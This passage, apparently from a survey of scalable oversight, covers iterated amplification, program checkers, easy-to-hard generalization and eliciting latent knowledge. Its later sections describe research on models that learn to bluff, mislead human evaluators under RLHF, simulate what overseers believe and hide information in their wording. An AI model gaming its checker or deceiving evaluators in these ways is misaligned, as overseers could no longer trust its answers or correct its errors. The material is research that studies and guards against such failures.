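- The label for σ³(1) came from three look-ups: 1 goes to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 5.

Working out σ⁶³(x) entirely by this method would take 63 look-ups, the same as applying σ 63 times. Training reduces the work because once X can answer questions about σ³¹ directly, each label for σ⁶³ takes two questions and one look-up.

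The same chain can pass on a mistake. If X gives 1 for σ³(5), the label for σ⁶(1) becomes 1 instead of 4. Nothing looks wrong, because 1 is a possible answer, and X then learns the false label and uses it for higher powers.

### Five tasks with a coded overseer

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five tasks. A short program played the part of H, and X was a transformer.

| Task | Question at full size | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
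|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powers | Where does x go after k steps, among 64 elements? | Halve k | 7,000 |
| Assignments | What is x, given 64 definitions such as x := f(y, z)? | Find y and z, then look up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree containing x, among 64 nodes? | Find a node on the way to the label and ask again from there | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y, with 64 nodes and 128 edges? | Find the first node on the path and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
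| Wildcard search | What do the values of f add up to over all six-bit strings that fit a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add | 10,000 |

For comparison, the team trained the same kind of model on correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown and about twice the computation per question. The overseer had to supply only thousands of demonstrations, because H′ could learn from them how to split questions and then produce the rest of the labels. X itself still didn't need fewer examples.

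Both methods needed a curriculum. Training began with structures of size 8 and moved up one size whenever X matched at least 85% of its current labels. Under amplification, H′ and X generated those labels, so the schedule didn't depend on correct answers. Training continued up to size 64, and the test problems were no larger. The experiment therefore measures whether constructed labels can replace correct ones and doesn't test extrapolation.

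The labels were slightly less accurate at each further level of splitting, since the overseer needs several correct answers from the level below. Some of the coded overseers could detect some of the wrong answers. In the shortest-path task, the program checks that the suggested first node is next to node x, and returns a question mark if it isn't. But if X gives the distance from that node as 7 when it is 4, the program adds 1 and returns 8 instead of 5.

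Christiano and colleagues list several simplifications in their experiments. A program replaced the human, so the results don't show whether people can break interesting real questions into subquestions. Correct answers were easy to compute, which simplified scoring but won't be true of the tasks that motivate the method. X learned by copying answers, whereas many applications would probably need a learned reward. The training questions also had to include every kind of subquestion the overseer might ask, and the team started with a set that met this requirement.

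### Checking a large answer against smaller ones

Computer scientists have long studied problems that someone could solve quickly with the answers to smaller problems of the same kind. Harsha, Mitropolsky and Rosen (2022), in *Downward Self-Reducibility in TFNP*, define a problem as downward self-reducible if a fast algorithm can solve any instance of size n by asking only for solutions to instances smaller than n. Satisfiability, the problem that NeuroSAT learned, has this property. Take the formula

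F = (x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x or z)

If x is false, F shrinks to "y and not y", which nothing can satisfy. If x is true, F shrinks to "z", which is satisfiable. F is satisfiable exactly when at least one of the two shorter formulas is.

An overseer can use this to check an untrusted program, but the check works much better for "yes" than for "no". Suppose the program wrongly answers "yes" for some formula. The overseer sets one variable to true, then to false, and asks about the two shorter formulas that result. If the program answers "no" to both, those answers contradict its earlier "yes". Otherwise the overseer picks a shorter formula that got a "yes" and repeats the step with the next variable. With n variables, the overseer reaches a contradiction or a complete assignment after at most n rounds, and substituting the assignment into the original formula exposes the mistake.

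Now suppose the program wrongly answers "no" for both F and the shorter formula "z". Its "no" for "y and not y" is correct. The three answers are consistent, so the check passes. Here one more step would reveal the error, because setting z to true satisfies "z". But in a formula with 50 variables, the contradiction may lie 50 levels down, and the overseer doesn't know which branch to follow. There are 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, complete assignments. As *#NFA admits an FPRAS* (2019) points out, the instances get smaller at each step but their number multiplies, so self-reducibility describes the structure of a problem but doesn't by itself give a way to solve it.

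A second program can help the overseer find which smaller instances to check. *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* (Hirahara, 2015) proves that if at least one of two programs is right on every input, an overseer can quickly find the correct answer to any downward self-reducible yes-or-no problem. If program A answers "yes" for F and program B answers "no", they must also disagree about a shorter formula that F depends on, unless one of them has contradicted itself. Here they disagree about "z", which the overseer can settle directly in A's favour. Each disagreement concerns a smaller instance than the last, so the search is short. If both programs make the same mistake, however, the overseer has no disagreement to trace.

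Some problems have answers that are easy to check, but solving small instances may not help solve large ones. Anyone can verify a factor of a large number by division, but Harsha and colleagues say it is an open question whether knowing the factors of all smaller numbers would make factoring easier. They prove that if it would, factoring would belong to an unexpectedly restricted class of problems, and they take this as evidence that it would not.

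### Program checkers and random questions

A general theory of such checks began with Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*. A program checker is a fast algorithm that can use random numbers and may put further questions to the program P. *Is Satisfiability Checkable?* (2004) gives the conditions it must meet for every program P and input x:

- If P is right on every input, the checker almost always accepts its answer on x.
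- If P is wrong on x, the checker almost always reports a fault.
- If P is right on x but wrong somewhere else, the checker may do either.

The checker therefore verifies one answer at a time, and it has to work even when P's answers to the further questions are wrong. Such checkers exist for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their nodes, and for some problems far harder than satisfiability. It was an open question in 2004 whether satisfiability has one, and Hirahara still listed it as unknown in 2015. Self-reduction provides a way to check "yes" answers, so the difficulty is in checking "no" answers.

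Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed a related method that compares a program's answers to problems of the same size. It first tests whether the program is right on most inputs, then uses the program to get reliable answers on all of them (summarized in Warmbrand, 2003, *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*). The simplest case is a function with f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), such as multiplying by 7 and taking the remainder after division by 101.

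Suppose a program for this function is usually right but fails on 40. The overseer picks a random number, say 83, and asks the program about 83 and 58, which add up to 40 once 101 is subtracted. The program returns 76 and 2, which add up to 78, the answer for 40. If the program is wrong on 1% of inputs, a random pair includes a wrong answer at most 2% of the time, and the majority answer over several random pairs is almost certain to be right.

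This method handles errors on rare inputs, such as the Neural GPUs' mistakes on single-digit products. But it needs an exact equation relating the answer on one input to the answers on other, random inputs, and a program that is right on most of those inputs.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took splitting to its limit on the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which needs 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right has essentially no chance of finishing in one attempt. Their system, MAKER, makes a separate model call for each move:

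1. The call receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move. It returns the next move and the new position.
2. MAKER discards the response if it is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, since both tend to accompany confused reasoning.
3. It repeats the call until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then passes the new position to the next call.

If each call is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right answer reaches a lead of k votes first with probability

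1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p = 99.9%, a lead of two gives about a 35% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and a lead of three raises that to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. Using GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that doesn't write long chains of thought, MAKER solved the whole puzzle without a mistake.

The errors weren't fully independent. The first two votes were both wrong on more steps than expected by chance, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding badly formatted responses reduced these shared errors, which mattered more than the small gain in average accuracy.

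People supplied most of the solution. They wrote the strategy into every prompt, decided what counted as a step, and chose what information to pass from one call to the next. They also knew the correct move at every step, so they could measure each model's accuracy on a random sample before choosing a model and the size of the lead. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested only execution, and that finding good ways to split a task remains an open problem. They report promising results from preliminary trials on multiplying large numbers, in which the models proposed the splits themselves.

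The method also needs the right answer to be the most common one at every step. *LEAD* tried one move per call with the same kind of voting on Checker Jumping. With o4-mini, this broke down beyond 11 checkers a side, a size that takes only 143 moves to solve. The model made almost no errors on most steps, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, and voting makes errors on those steps more likely. At 40% accuracy, the right answer wins 23% of the time if winning takes a lead of three votes, and under 2% of the time if it takes a lead of ten.

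Splitting the task into single moves removed the context o4-mini needed to notice its own mistakes. Predicting several moves ahead, and pooling predictions that started from different positions, let it solve puzzles with up to 13 checkers a side. Models differed largely in which steps they struggled with, so a group of different models might get past some of these steps.

### Questions that resist splitting

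The main objection to iterated amplification is that many real questions don't break into parts that are easier to judge. A scientist may have to consider a whole hypothesis at once to see what is wrong with it, and a large program may have a flaw in how distant parts interact even though each part looks fine by itself. The method also splits subquestions, so a single one that can't be split can make every answer built on it unreliable. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers an alternative for tasks that are hard to decompose and no single expert can verify. It leaves the task whole and collects "complementary labels", in which experts rule out answers within their own fields.

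Christiano and colleagues anticipated the objection in 2018. They give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Copies of the model could estimate costs, compare travel times and look for risks, while a person decides how much each consideration matters. Dividing the work doesn't have to be efficient, since ten copies that do 10% better than one would still provide a useful training signal. The copies can work one after another, which helps with tasks that are hard to do in parallel, and they have no office politics. Human organizations face all these difficulties and still often outperform individuals.

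The reply requires only that a group of copies do better than one copy, but this has to remain true after every round of training. Once the group does no better, X has nothing more to learn from it. The comparison with organizations is also limited, because companies and governments learn from results such as lost customers and failed projects. Iterated amplification is meant for questions where that feedback is missing or arrives years too late.

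A recent experiment gives some reason for caution about splitting questions into smaller ones. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions about topics such as factual accuracy, deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. In one condition, Gemini split each question into subtasks, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The accuracy of three-person panels rose from 62.5% without help to 64.5%. But on the questions that Gemini got wrong when working alone, the panels' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, so they corrected fewer of the model's errors.

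The raters had much less control than the 2018 proposal gives the overseer. Gemini chose the subtasks, and on the largest dataset it had already answered 96% of them.

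## Easy and hard questions where difficulty is not size

A 40-digit sum takes more work than a 20-digit one but no new knowledge, because two-digit sums already include every column step. Exam questions can also be hard because they require knowledge that easier questions don't contain. A student needs quantum mechanics to explain how an electron can pass through a barrier, but no third-grade science question contains it, so correct labels on third-grade questions can't teach it to a model. If the model can still answer the harder question, it must have learned the physics elsewhere, usually from its pretraining text.

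Difficulty also has no single measure. Sums can be ranked by their number of digits, but a question can be hard because few people have studied the subject, because the answer combines many facts, or because the reasoning is long. Which of two questions is harder can depend on which of these we measure.

### Easy examples for hard questions

Hase and colleagues compared seven measures of question difficulty. Six reflect difficulty for people: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, the length of the question, the length of the answer and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is how poorly smaller language models predict the correct answer. Models were generally less accurate on questions that were harder by these measures, but the measures were only weakly correlated with each other.

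The main experiments used Llama 2, an open model from 2023, in a version that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The team put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt before each hard question, without changing the model's weights. They compared accuracy with easy examples, with hard examples and with none. Their measure is the Supervision Gap Recovered:

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

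All three terms are accuracies on hard questions. If the model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, the SGR is (58 − 50)/(60 − 50), or 80%. The formula resembles the PGR from weak-to-strong generalization, but its baseline is the same model without examples, whereas the PGR uses a weaker supervisor as the baseline.

| Dataset | Easy examples | Hard test questions | SGR |
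|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | grades 3–5 | grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| MMLU (science and mathematics) | high school | college | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no trivia) | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8k (arithmetic word problems) | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

Hase and colleagues conclude that easy examples usually recover 70–100% of the gap. The ARC result is fairly precise, but the 95% confidence interval for StrategyQA includes zero, which would mean that easy examples didn't help at all. The intervals are wide partly because examples of any difficulty sometimes helped only modestly, so the formula divides one small number by another. Across all MMLU questions, for instance, ten examples of mixed difficulty raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.8%.

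A model can also perform poorly even with a high SGR. On the hardest GSM8k problems, the model scored between 23.7% and 28.2%, depending on the difficulty of the examples. Easy examples worked nearly as well as hard ones there, but the model still got most answers wrong.

Easy examples became less useful as the gap in difficulty widened. On college science and mathematics questions, the SGR was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones. But people label easy questions more accurately. In an MMLU test using a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, easy data gave better results than hard data once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

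### Training a judge on easy problems

Sun and colleagues used MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They provided questions and solutions for levels 1–3, which they treated as easy, but only questions for levels 4–5. They trained one model to write solutions and another, called a reward model, to score how likely a solution is to be correct. They trained the reward model on easy problems and then used it to score solutions to hard ones.

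These scores had two uses. In weighted voting, the solver writes many solutions to a problem, and each solution's vote counts in proportion to its score. In reinforcement learning, the solver trains to write solutions that score highly, including solutions to hard problems whose answers it never receives.

Weighted voting over 1,024 solutions per problem solved 52.5% of a 500-problem test set, and a smaller solver trained by reinforcement learning solved 34.0%. Both figures cover all five difficulty levels, and most of the gain from reinforcement learning was on easy problems. The table shows the smaller solver's accuracy before and after reinforcement learning, for two sets of training solutions.

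| Training solutions | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 28.2% → 45.4% | 12.2% → 14.9% |
| MetaMath | 44.1% → 53.8% | 14.9% → 16.0% |

About 260 of the test problems are hard (levels 4–5), so the two gains on them amount to roughly seven and three problems. The voting results are better evidence that the reward model works on hard problems, because the model's advantage over an unweighted vote was larger on those than on easy ones.

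A similar test on programming also gave positive results. The team trained a solver and a reward model on introductory problems only. When the reward model chose the best of 16 programs, the larger solver fully solved 10.7% of interview-level problems, compared with 6.0% when it wrote a single program. On competition problems, it solved three out of 100 instead of one.

Judging solutions may carry over to hard problems better than solving does, because a judge only has to check the steps that a solver has to find. A competition problem may need an unusual idea, but most lines of its solution can be the same ordinary algebra found in easy problems. Sun and colleagues found some support for this in a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right. Its scores agreed more closely with those of a model trained to check individual steps than with the final-answer labels, suggesting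 that it had learned to recognize faulty steps.

This advantage depends on hard solutions being made of familiar steps. If a step relies on a theorem unfamiliar to the judge, training on easy problems won't help the judge check it.

### Difficulty measured by what models get wrong

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, came to a much less favourable conclusion. They estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models on a public leaderboard, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. In its simplest form, the chance that a model with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty β is

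P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded answers.

The team did this for six benchmarks, including ARC, GSM8k and MATH, and divided the questions in each into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest. They fine-tuned models on one group at a time, tested them on the other nine, and compared each model's scores with its scores before fine-tuning. The seven models had between 1 billion and 14 billion weights and had already been trained to follow instructions.

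Training on one group helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes accuracy fell below its level before training. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a model trained on the easiest group improved on neighbouring groups but did much worse on the harder half. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either. On ARC, hardly any training group improved results on any other.

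Fine-tuning itself may have caused some of the losses, since the ARC groups have only 117 questions each and training on so few can damage a model that already works well. However, that wouldn't explain why nearby groups did better than distant ones.

The two sets of findings are compatible, for three reasons:

- **They use different baselines.** Hase and colleagues compare easy examples with hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues compare a fine-tuned model with its earlier self. If neither easy nor hard data improve a model, easy data can be just as good as hard data and still useless. This may be what happened on ARC. Llama 2 improved from 85.9% to 91.8% with ten examples, but a model that already follows instructions has probably made that kind of gain before the experiment begins.
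- **Questions that are easy for people can be hard for models.** Kordi and colleagues found that questions from a given school grade were spread almost evenly over the ten groups. A set of third-grade questions therefore includes some that models find very hard, so the gap between easy and hard data in the earlier work was smaller for models than it looked.
- **The gaps differ in size.** Most earlier tests divided questions into two or three levels. With ten groups, researchers can compare much more extreme cases, and Hase and colleagues also saw a decline when the gap was large.

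Human measures of difficulty are closer to what an overseer needs to know, because the checkable range depends on what people can judge. They match difficulty for models only weakly, which is partly good news because people can correctly label some questions that are hard for models. But a question's grade level doesn't measure whether people can check an answer to it. Many college questions are difficult to solve but easy to mark with a textbook, and none of the seven measures identifies questions that nobody can mark.

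### The same procedure in a different form

Hard exam questions can differ from easy ones in subject, wording and format at once. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) separates a change in size from a change in form. Its main task is to find the shortest time a job can take when some steps can happen in parallel.

In one example, the task is to work out how quickly a lawn can be mowed. Getting the mower out takes 5 minutes. Checking the fuel (5 minutes) and the parts (15 minutes) can then happen at the same time, followed by starting the mower (5 minutes) and mowing (60 minutes). The shortest possible time is the total for the slowest sequence of steps that must be done in order, which is 5 + 15 + 5 + 60 = 85 minutes.

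Each problem has three forms: ordinary English, a list of connections in a graph, and a Python program with its input. The same procedure solves all three. In the test of size, models trained on problems whose graphs had at most 14 nodes and edges in total were then given larger problems in the same form. Every training method except the simplest, which fine-tunes on final answers without any reasoning, improved accuracy on the larger problems.

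Training on one form barely improved results on the others and sometimes made them worse. A model trained on graphs did well on graphs, but on problems in English it added up all the times. For the lawn, that would give 90 minutes. Training on graphs helped if some training in English followed. A small model trained first on graphs and then on English got 78.2% of the English problems right, compared with 69.8% after the same number of steps on English alone.

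The first premise of the inference from small cases to large ones is that one rule is right throughout. This premise holds completely in this experiment because the three forms are the same problem, yet the models didn't carry the rule from one form to another. Results on extrapolating to larger instances are therefore weak evidence about unchecked work that differs from the checked work in appearance as well as size.

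In another example where only the amount of work grows, *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports that a small language model trained on Rubik's Cubes scrambled with up to three turns could also solve cubes scrambled with four or five.

### Does training only draw out what the model already knows?

Hase and colleagues suggest that ten easy examples drew out scientific knowledge Llama 2 already had, perhaps by encouraging it to give true answers instead of merely likely text. They don't think the examples taught it new science. The examples did more than show the model the answer format, since accuracy on hard questions varied with the difficulty of the examples even when the format was the same.

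Reinforcement learning might seem more likely to add abilities. In the usual method for mathematics, a model writes several solutions to each problem, a program compares the final answers with the correct one, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. Researchers therefore often measure the chance of at least one success in k attempts:

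pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where p is the chance of success in one attempt. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises p to 50%, the model looks far more capable on its first attempt, but the solution was already within its reach.

Several studies find that hard problems benefit least:

- *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) trained separate models on each of five levels of difficulty. The models trained on easier problems didn't generalize to harder ones.
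- *POPE* (2026) finds that training makes models better at problems they can already solve sometimes, while progress stops on problems they almost never solve.
- *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) selected problems that a model had failed in all 64 attempts. Training on these directly brought little or no improvement, even with correct answers to check against. Rewriting them in easier formats did help, and the gains carried over to the original versions.

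Chance affects which of these categories a problem falls into. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 27% chance of failing all 64 attempts, so a second test could easily classify the problem differently. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) finds that problems change category even when the model hasn't changed. It also finds that success rates do improve on problems previously reported as unlearnable, at about a third of the rate for other problems.

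In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) try to explain why some researchers see new abilities after reinforcement learning while others see only existing ones becoming more reliable. They argue that a pretrained model relies heavily on what it has already learned, so reinforcement learning changes it only slightly. In a small experiment, they trained an image classifier on data with common and rare classes, then continued with reinforcement learning. The more uneven the classes were in the first stage, the longer the network took to learn the rare ones.

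They found a similar pattern in language models. Training on a mixture of easy and hard problems mostly improved performance on the easy ones. Training on hard problems added the most new abilities, but when it went on for long, the model lost the ability to solve some easy problems. New abilities are easy to see in an unfamiliar subject, where a model has little to lose. In mathematics, where it starts out strong, the losses can hide the gains. A mixture may be the safest choice in practice. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), which trained models with feedback from a teacher model, found that using only very easy or only very hard mathematics problems generally gave worse results than using a varied set.

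Drawing out existing knowledge could be enough for oversight, as Burns and colleagues hope. But the objection limits what the exam results can show. Pretraining text includes a great deal of college physics, with explanations and worked answers, but no answers to questions that nobody has been able to answer. A model would have to work those out itself, and a few easy labels would then have to draw out that knowledge too.

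The small networks trained on sums had no earlier knowledge, so their success had to come from the training examples and their design. That success is evidence that a network can learn a rule from small cases. The exam experiments are evidence that a few easy labels can lead a model to use knowledge it already had, and neither kind of success implies the other.

### Test questions with known answers

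As with sums and graphs, researchers could score the hard questions only because someone knew the answers. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to questions that people can't reliably answer however hard they try, such as unsolved scientific problems. They also couldn't rule out that the test questions and their answers were in the models' pretraining text. A model that had memorized the answer to a college question would seem to have generalized from easy examples. Kordi and colleagues' benchmarks have the same problem.

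Test sets are also tidier than real work. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use only easy labels or no labels. For the easy labels, they trained a classifier on the model's internal activations to tell true from false in simple statements comparing two numbers. They then used it to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a word problem.

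When the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Unusual punctuation or verb tenses reduced accuracy much less. In another test, the methods were supposed to judge whether political statements were true, but nearly all sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

The methods were also overconfident. When tested on a mixture of mathematics solutions and political opinions, their confidence was about as high for the opinions as for the mathematics, although the opinions had no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning, so other methods may work better. The researchers noticed these failures because they had added the misleading features themselves and had the correct answers. An overseer without those answers might not notice until the errors caused serious harm.

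## When the model learns what the checker accepts

Most of the rival rules so far, such as adding only the last 20 columns, get the task wrong in some fixed way. Whenever someone marks a model's answers, another rival rule is to give whatever answer the marker will accept.

### A calculator with twenty digits

Suppose the checker is a calculator with a 20-digit display. If a sum fits, the display shows all of it, and the checker accepts only that answer. If the sum is longer, the display shows its last 20 digits and an overflow mark, and the checker accepts any number that ends in those digits. One model always gives the true sum, while another gives any answer the checker accepts. The table shows the same setup with a three-digit display.

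| Problem | True sum | Display | Accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 653 + 49 | 702 | 702 | 702 |
| 4,653 + 2,049 | 6,702 | 702, overflow | 702, 1,702, 6,702 and every other number ending in 702 |

With the 20-digit display, the two models score the same on every sum of up to 20 digits. For a 100-digit sum, the checker accepts 10⁸⁰ different answers of up to 100 digits, and only one of them is correct. Adding long sums to the training data doesn't help if the same checker marks them, because both models still get full marks.

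A model that adds only the last 20 columns would also pass, but a 40-digit calculator would reveal its errors. If the second model's input shows which calculator is in use, then after the upgrade it will be right on numbers of up to 40 digits and unreliable on longer ones. An overseer who tests it with the better calculator will find no errors and may wrongly conclude that it can add.

Suppose the calculator has a fault and drops the carry whenever both digits in a column are 9, so it shows 19 + 19 as 28. A model that gives true sums loses marks on these problems, but one that reproduces the calculator's answers does not. A weak supervisor's systematic errors penalize correct answers in the same way. When the labels are correct, the two models score the same.

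### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same tie for questions about the world. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People approve plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans may be too complicated for people to follow, and one of those might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

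To predict that misleading video correctly, the predictor has to represent the trick in some form. The researchers therefore want to train a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The simplest training method uses only situations that people fully understand, and relies on the reporter to generalize to the rest. At least two reporters would do perfectly in training:

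- The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point with the diamond and checks whether it lies inside the room.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the plan and the video, and gives that answer.

When the thief fools the camera, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

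Better labels rule out some simulators of human judgment, but others still fit the labels as well as a model that reports the truth. A person could plan some tampering that would fool other people, then label the result correctly. That rules out a simulator of an ordinary viewer, but not one that notices everything a person could notice. If AI assistants teach people more about the vault, the labels still don't rule out a simulator of people with that training, which fails on tricks that rely on something even they don't understand.

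### Which reporter is simpler?

Training often favours simple rules, which might lead the model to learn the direct translator rather than the human simulator. The translator looks simpler because it only has to locate each human concept in the predictor's state, while the simulator has to contain a person's whole picture of the world and a way of reasoning with it.

However, the simulator's size depends on people, while the translator's depends on the predictor. If the predictor represents the vault as solid objects, a short rule can find the diamond. If it represents molecules, atoms or physical fields, the rule gets longer, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper limit on its length. A preference for short rules would then favour the translator for small predictors and the simulator for large ones.

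Researchers have proposed many other ways to favour the translator. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues worked, held a competition for such ideas and received 197 proposals. The table gives two proposals from the original report, then two from ARC's *ELK prize results*.

| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | ARC's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
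| Penalize computing time | The translator can reuse the predictor's work, while the simulator has to reason like a person from scratch | The training questions may need too little reasoning for this to matter |
| Penalize use of the predictor's later results | The predictor may work out the theft before it works out the video | If a thief disables the camera and steals only when nobody can notice, what people will believe is settled before the theft |
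| Require similar answers in similar situations | If a thief puts up a fake screen a little faster each time, the simulator's answer flips once the screen is too fast to see | Similar situations can have very different internal states, and the reverse, just as adding "not" changes a sentence |
| Reward answers that help another AI system | True answers carry useful information | The reporter can hide information in its wording, or in answers that nobody can check |

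ARC rejects a method if it can describe any plausible case in which the method fails. The counterexamples therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but they are little evidence of how often it would fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues thought penalizing computing time was much more promising than the other ideas they had considered until then, because well-chosen training questions might reduce how much computation the translator needs.

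Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the problem into theorems. They call an agent honest if it gives the answer that is most probable according to its own model of the world. An "evaluation simulator" instead gives the answer that its evaluator thinks most probable. They consider agents that perform as well as possible at their objective in every situation, and prove two results:

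- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every such agent is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator is always right in training but wrong in some other situation, training may still produce an evaluation simulator.

The second result applies to training methods that do not favor one agent over another when both do equally well in training. It shows that these methods cannot guarantee an honest agent, but it does not give the probability of a dishonest one. Real training is more likely to find some of the rules that fit the data than others, so experiments have to show which ones. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the people and the agent share the same concepts, so they do not address the difficulty of translating from a predictor whose concepts are unfamiliar.

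### When a bluff earns more

Several experiments have rewarded models for answers that pass a check, whether or not the answers are correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training on human approval raised approval but did not necessarily make the answers more correct. Evaluators also accepted more wrong answers after the training.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) measured when such training makes a model bluff. In one task, small language models judged whether a Python function was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function failed, which a program could confirm. It could also answer "correct" and receive a reward without any check.

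Suppose the function is buggy. If "correct" earns b, a valid failing input earns r, and the model finds a valid one with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average and a bluff earns b. Honesty should survive when

pr / b > 1

One model's attempts succeeded 73.5% of the time at the start, so the reward for a valid input had to be at least 1.36 times (1/0.735) the reward for a bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the formula in seven conditions, including a logic task and school mathematics with "I don't know" as the safe answer. No run above the threshold ended with honesty collapsed. Honesty usually collapsed in runs well below it, but some runs just below it recovered because the model got better at finding valid answers. When the team rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, honesty collapsed in every run below the threshold.

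Raising the reward for honest attempts too far caused the opposite error. With pr/b at 3, one model called only 45% of the correct programs correct, and another only 52%.

A possible remedy is to tell the model how reliable its checker is. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, asked a model whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how easily the simulated evaluator was swayed, which the prompt stated. In the final test, the prompt described a strict evaluator of a kind absent from training. The rate of false agreement was 21.6% for models trained with the descriptions and 47.9% for models trained without them.

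In the calculator example, this would mean training with displays of several labelled sizes and then asking for an answer that would satisfy a display of unlimited size. The method worked with six of nine seeds. The trainer also has to know how unreliable the evaluator is on each example.

All three experiments rewarded some wrong answers during training. They support the argument that faulty labels favour learning what the checker accepts, but they don't show what happens when every label is correct and the hard cases are unlabelled.

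### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano proposed an experiment closer to that case. Trainers take a language model that has learned English and French from ordinary text, with few translations, and train it to answer questions in English about French sentences. They can check its answers about grammar with a textbook and about word meanings with a dictionary. They leave out questions about tone, such as whether the speaker sounds angry or sad. The model must have learned something about tone, because that helps it predict the next word of a French text. Bilingual graders then check whether its answers about tone reflect what it has learned.

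Christiano guessed that training on two kinds of question wouldn't be enough. He thought success was more likely if people also rewarded plausible answers about tone without knowing whether they were true. A plausible answer might cite a particular word as a sign of sadness. This training would reward both models that tell the truth and models that bluff well, but correct labels on the other two kinds of question might favour the truthful ones. He put the chance of a strong positive result at perhaps 50%.

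He also set out what each result would mean:

- If models learned to bluff convincingly and honesty didn't carry over, that would seriously challenge the most optimistic views of AI safety.
- If honesty did carry over, pessimists should become somewhat less worried. The main remaining reason for concern would be that smarter systems might learn to tell people what they want to hear, a problem he didn't expect in models like GPT-3.
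- If models failed for more ordinary reasons, researchers could start studying those reasons at once.

The main doubt about the exam results applies here too, because honest answers about French are common in pretraining text. Christiano suggested that a better test would be a model that plays StarCraft and explains the game without having read any human commentary on it.

### Sixty-nine changes of subject

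Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested reward models that judge which of two responses follows an instruction better, a task on which guessing scores 50%. They trained the models on one kind of instruction and tested them on another, using 69 such pairs.

Some pairs involved only a large change between the training and test tasks, and the results were often good. LLaMA-30B, an open model from 2023, scored 84% on US history questions after training on Python programming. After training on easy visual puzzles, it scored 75% on much harder ones.

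Other pairs tested whether the model had learned to judge how well a response follows the instruction or had learned to judge something that usually accompanies this. One instruction asked for the name of an animal that barks and told the responder not to use capital letters, even though using them would earn $100. Reward models often scored the disobedient answer higher on instructions of this kind. They also scored accurate answers higher when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones. Larger models did better on the large changes of subject but, on average, no better on these tests.

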